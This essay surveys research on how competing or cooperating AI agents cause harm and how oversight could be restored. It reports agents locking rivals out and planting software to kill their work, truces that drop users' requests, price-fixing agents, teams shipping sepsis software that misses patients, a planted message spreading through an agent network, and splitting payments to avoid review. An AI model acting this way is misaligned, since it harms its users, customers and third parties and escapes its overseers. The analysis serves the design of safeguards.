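### A bad outcome without a broken rule

In Guo and colleagues' simulation of competing websites, sites that rewrote their profiles gained at users' expense because the agents had limited information. The user's agent had to choose a site before reading any of its documents, so it couldn't check the profile's claims first. Each site's agent learned only from requests its site had won. If a new claim brought in more requests, the agent tended to keep it, even when the final answers never cited the site's documents. The agent also had no record of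 any better site that its own had displaced.

For one request about the history of golf tourism in Spain, Academia.edu won a place with a rewritten profile, although it had repeatedly supplied nothing useful for similar requests.

The remedy used records from the whole market to credit sites for useful past answers and to remove those that kept failing to deliver. On a 100-point scale, the quality of website selection fell from 51.9 to 50.7 when sites rewrote their profiles, and rose to 52.8 with the remedy. Credit alone raised it to 52.1 and removal alone to only 50.9, probably because removing a poor site doesn't help much unless the platform can identify a better one.

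The harm was small, ranging from 0.4 points in one repeat to 1.25 in the main run. The user's agent chose the same way throughout, so the experiment shows where adaptation by one side can lead but doesn't test a race between two. Still, nobody could have found the problem from one party's records alone, because the sites' records showed rising exposure and users received plausible answers. Trivedi and colleagues argue more generally that a system can meet its specification perfectly and still make things worse once other systems adapt to it.

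### When an arms race starts

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, let both sides adapt. In this game, six agents each start with 100 and decide every round how much to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and the agents split it equally. An agent that contributes 1 therefore gets back only 0.25, although all six gain if everyone contributes. Agents can also pay to punish each other.

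Three agents followed written principles for generous cooperators and three followed principles for free-riders. An AI model, GPT-OSS-120B, revised each faction's principles in turn to score better against the other's latest version. Over 30 revisions, the cooperators' score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and the free-riders' from 0.18 to 0.78. The two scores stayed roughly level for the last ten revisions, and the same happened when the pool grew at a higher or lower rate.

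Despite the paper's title, the outcome was closer to a settlement than an arms race. Both factions scored near 0.8, the highest score possible under the paper's formula. The formula also adds points for using the pool and deducts points for free-riding within a faction, which gave the free-riders a reason to reform that real ones wouldn't have. When the researchers rewarded the free-riders only for lowering the cooperators' score, that score stayed at about 0.2.

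In a second game, each faction gathered materials for its own buildings and could attack or rob the other. When each faction's score depended only on its own results, no contest developed, and the faction initially instructed to sabotage its opponents took up building instead. When the researchers then scored each faction on its lead over the other, the cooperators' early lead disappeared and the advantage moved back and forth. The cooperators finished with a score of 0.19, compared with at least 0.65 when scores were separate, though their principles never changed in that earlier run.

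An arms race therefore developed only when agents were rewarded for the other side's loss. That incentive exists when two companies divide a fixed sum of money, but not when two users share a server with room for both.

How much each faction can see may also matter. When one faction could see all six agents' actions and the other only its own, the better-informed faction finished 0.42 ahead, compared with 0.27 when both could see everything. But these were single runs, with each score averaged over only two games, so the difference could be chance.

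### Turf wars and truces

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more direct conflict. Three copies of a model had instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Each copy started with no information about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, watching for four hours each time.

The agents treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction. They locked one another out of the machine and planted software that kept shutting down their rivals' work. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first locked the others out.

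This experiment comes closest to a laboratory test of the conflict spirals that SIPRI's researchers imagined between states, and it suggests that such spirals can start without hostile instructions. But all three agents worked on one machine and could disable each other, whereas a hospital's agent normally can't disable an insurer's. The agents were also copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to agree on a truce.

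A truce between agents can be bad for their users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a competition to decide which programming language performed best. In one run, the agent working in Rust proposed tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents conceded and abandoned what their users had asked for.

Agents also cooperated at customers' expense. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel to communicate, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

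Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that training agents to cooperate may make collusion more likely, while training them to compete may produce conflict. An overseer who counts only conflicts would rate the price-fixing agents as well behaved.

### Whose job is it to check?

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why a team of agents can act less safely than one agent running the same model. In their main task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating those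 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

A team consisted of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, with each programmer responsible for one part of the software. With the model Mythos Preview, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's software than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two.

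The main explanation was *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it would miss sick patients, or to fix it when they noticed. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84% of the average gap. They accounted for much less in a second task, a news recommender.

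The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average increase in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| Written safety document | 15 |
| Named safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and document | 32 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |

The safety lead, one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the whole system and was allowed to change anyone's work. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work.

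These teams had a common goal and shared files, and they ran only on Claude models. Paliskara and colleagues provide a better guide to what happens when agents serve different users. When agents shared a computing budget, having a lead agent improved results. Groups of four or eight with a lead beat the single agent if the lead was told to rank jobs by value. In group orders, allowing only a lead to check out made almost no difference. Of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, 47% succeeded with a lead and 46% succeeded when the researchers reran them without changes.

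Even these users were closer to colleagues than to rivals. An insurer would not let a hospital's agent rewrite its decisions, so a safety lead's authority would not carry over to rivals. Agents would probably still ignore problems outside their own tasks, because they have even less reason to fix a harm that falls on their principal's opponent. Rivals at least complain when they are harmed, so harm should be most likely to go unaddressed when it falls on third parties, who have no agent in the exchange.

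### What one principal can't see or stop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of a company whose agent orders coffee. The agent writes "18" and "03-07-2026", meaning 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads this as 18 crates on 3 July. Each company's log covers only its own side and shows a correct order, so somebody would have to compare the two logs to find the mistake.

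With more agents, even two logs may not be enough. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. One planted message circulated among six agents for over twelve minutes and used more than 100 calls to AI models, at the expense of the people the agents served. It stopped only when the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. Microsoft Research notes that some harmful patterns are visible only to somebody who can trace messages across the whole network.

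A principal who spots trouble can pause their own agent, but the other side's agent will carry on. In the dispute over invoices, going without an agent cut what a company kept from 20 to 0.8. If the work is spread evenly over time, pausing for 1% of the time lowers the average to about 19.8, and pausing for half the time lowers it to 10.4. Short pauses therefore lose little unless they coincide with a deadline. A long pause to investigate is much harder to justify unless both sides stop.

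### Four ways to restore oversight

*Shared incident logs* would deal most directly with records split between the parties. Disputes between agents need something like the London Stock Exchange's records of failed orders. But a log that competitors can read at any time could help them collude, since the pricing agents needed only a public list to do so. A safer arrangement would have each side deposit its records with a neutral body, which would open them after a complaint. Agent identifiers would connect each entry to somebody responsible. Such a log would help people investigate harm, but not stop it as it happens.

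*Limits on the rate of moves* can do that. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, one run produced 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. A limit set by whoever runs the shared system slows both sides equally, so neither gains from the other's restraint. The limit should apply to each principal, because a company could get around a per-agent limit by running more agents. Rate limits don't prevent slow harm. The websites in Guo and colleagues' simulation revised their profiles at most once a day, and any reasonable limit would have allowed that.

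*Human review at set thresholds* saves attention for the decisions that matter most. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, 20 of them involving more than $1,000, and a person needs four minutes to check one. Checking them all would take about 67 hours, but checking only those 20 would take 80 minutes. An agent could avoid review by splitting a $5,000 refund into ten payments of $500, so the threshold should apply to the running total with each counterparty.

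Waiting for a reviewer can also give a faster rival the advantage. Reid and colleagues suggest cancellation periods for high-value commitments, so that a deal can go ahead immediately and people still have time to undo it. Cancelling can't undo a data leak or recover some payments, so for those they recommend approval in advance.

Some checks don't need a person. Paliskara and colleagues had the ordering system block checkout until the agent had read its messages. When they reran the failed Opus 5 runs with this check, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged.

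*Duties on deployers* would make somebody responsible for each agent. Reid and colleagues want that party to answer for the agent's actions and the safeguards around it. This is the nearest equivalent to a safety lead, but each party would be responsible for only one side of an exchange between agents.

A duty to test how agents interact with other parties' agents would cover more. Anderson found very few such tests in the safety reports that AI companies publish with their models. Tests of a single agent are a poor substitute, and even a test of one team can mislead. For example, Mythos Preview had the largest safety gap of any model on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news recommender.

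When no deployer has broken a rule, it makes more sense to put the duty on the platform. In the website simulation, only the platform had the records that revealed the harm and the power to change how sites were chosen. But a real platform might profit from the harm, so an outside body would also need access to those records.

All four measures work best when both sides have a common rule-maker, which Reid and colleagues note the open internet lacks. A deployer there can restrict its own agent's powers and refuse to deal with agents it can't verify, but it can't make the other side keep a log or slow down.
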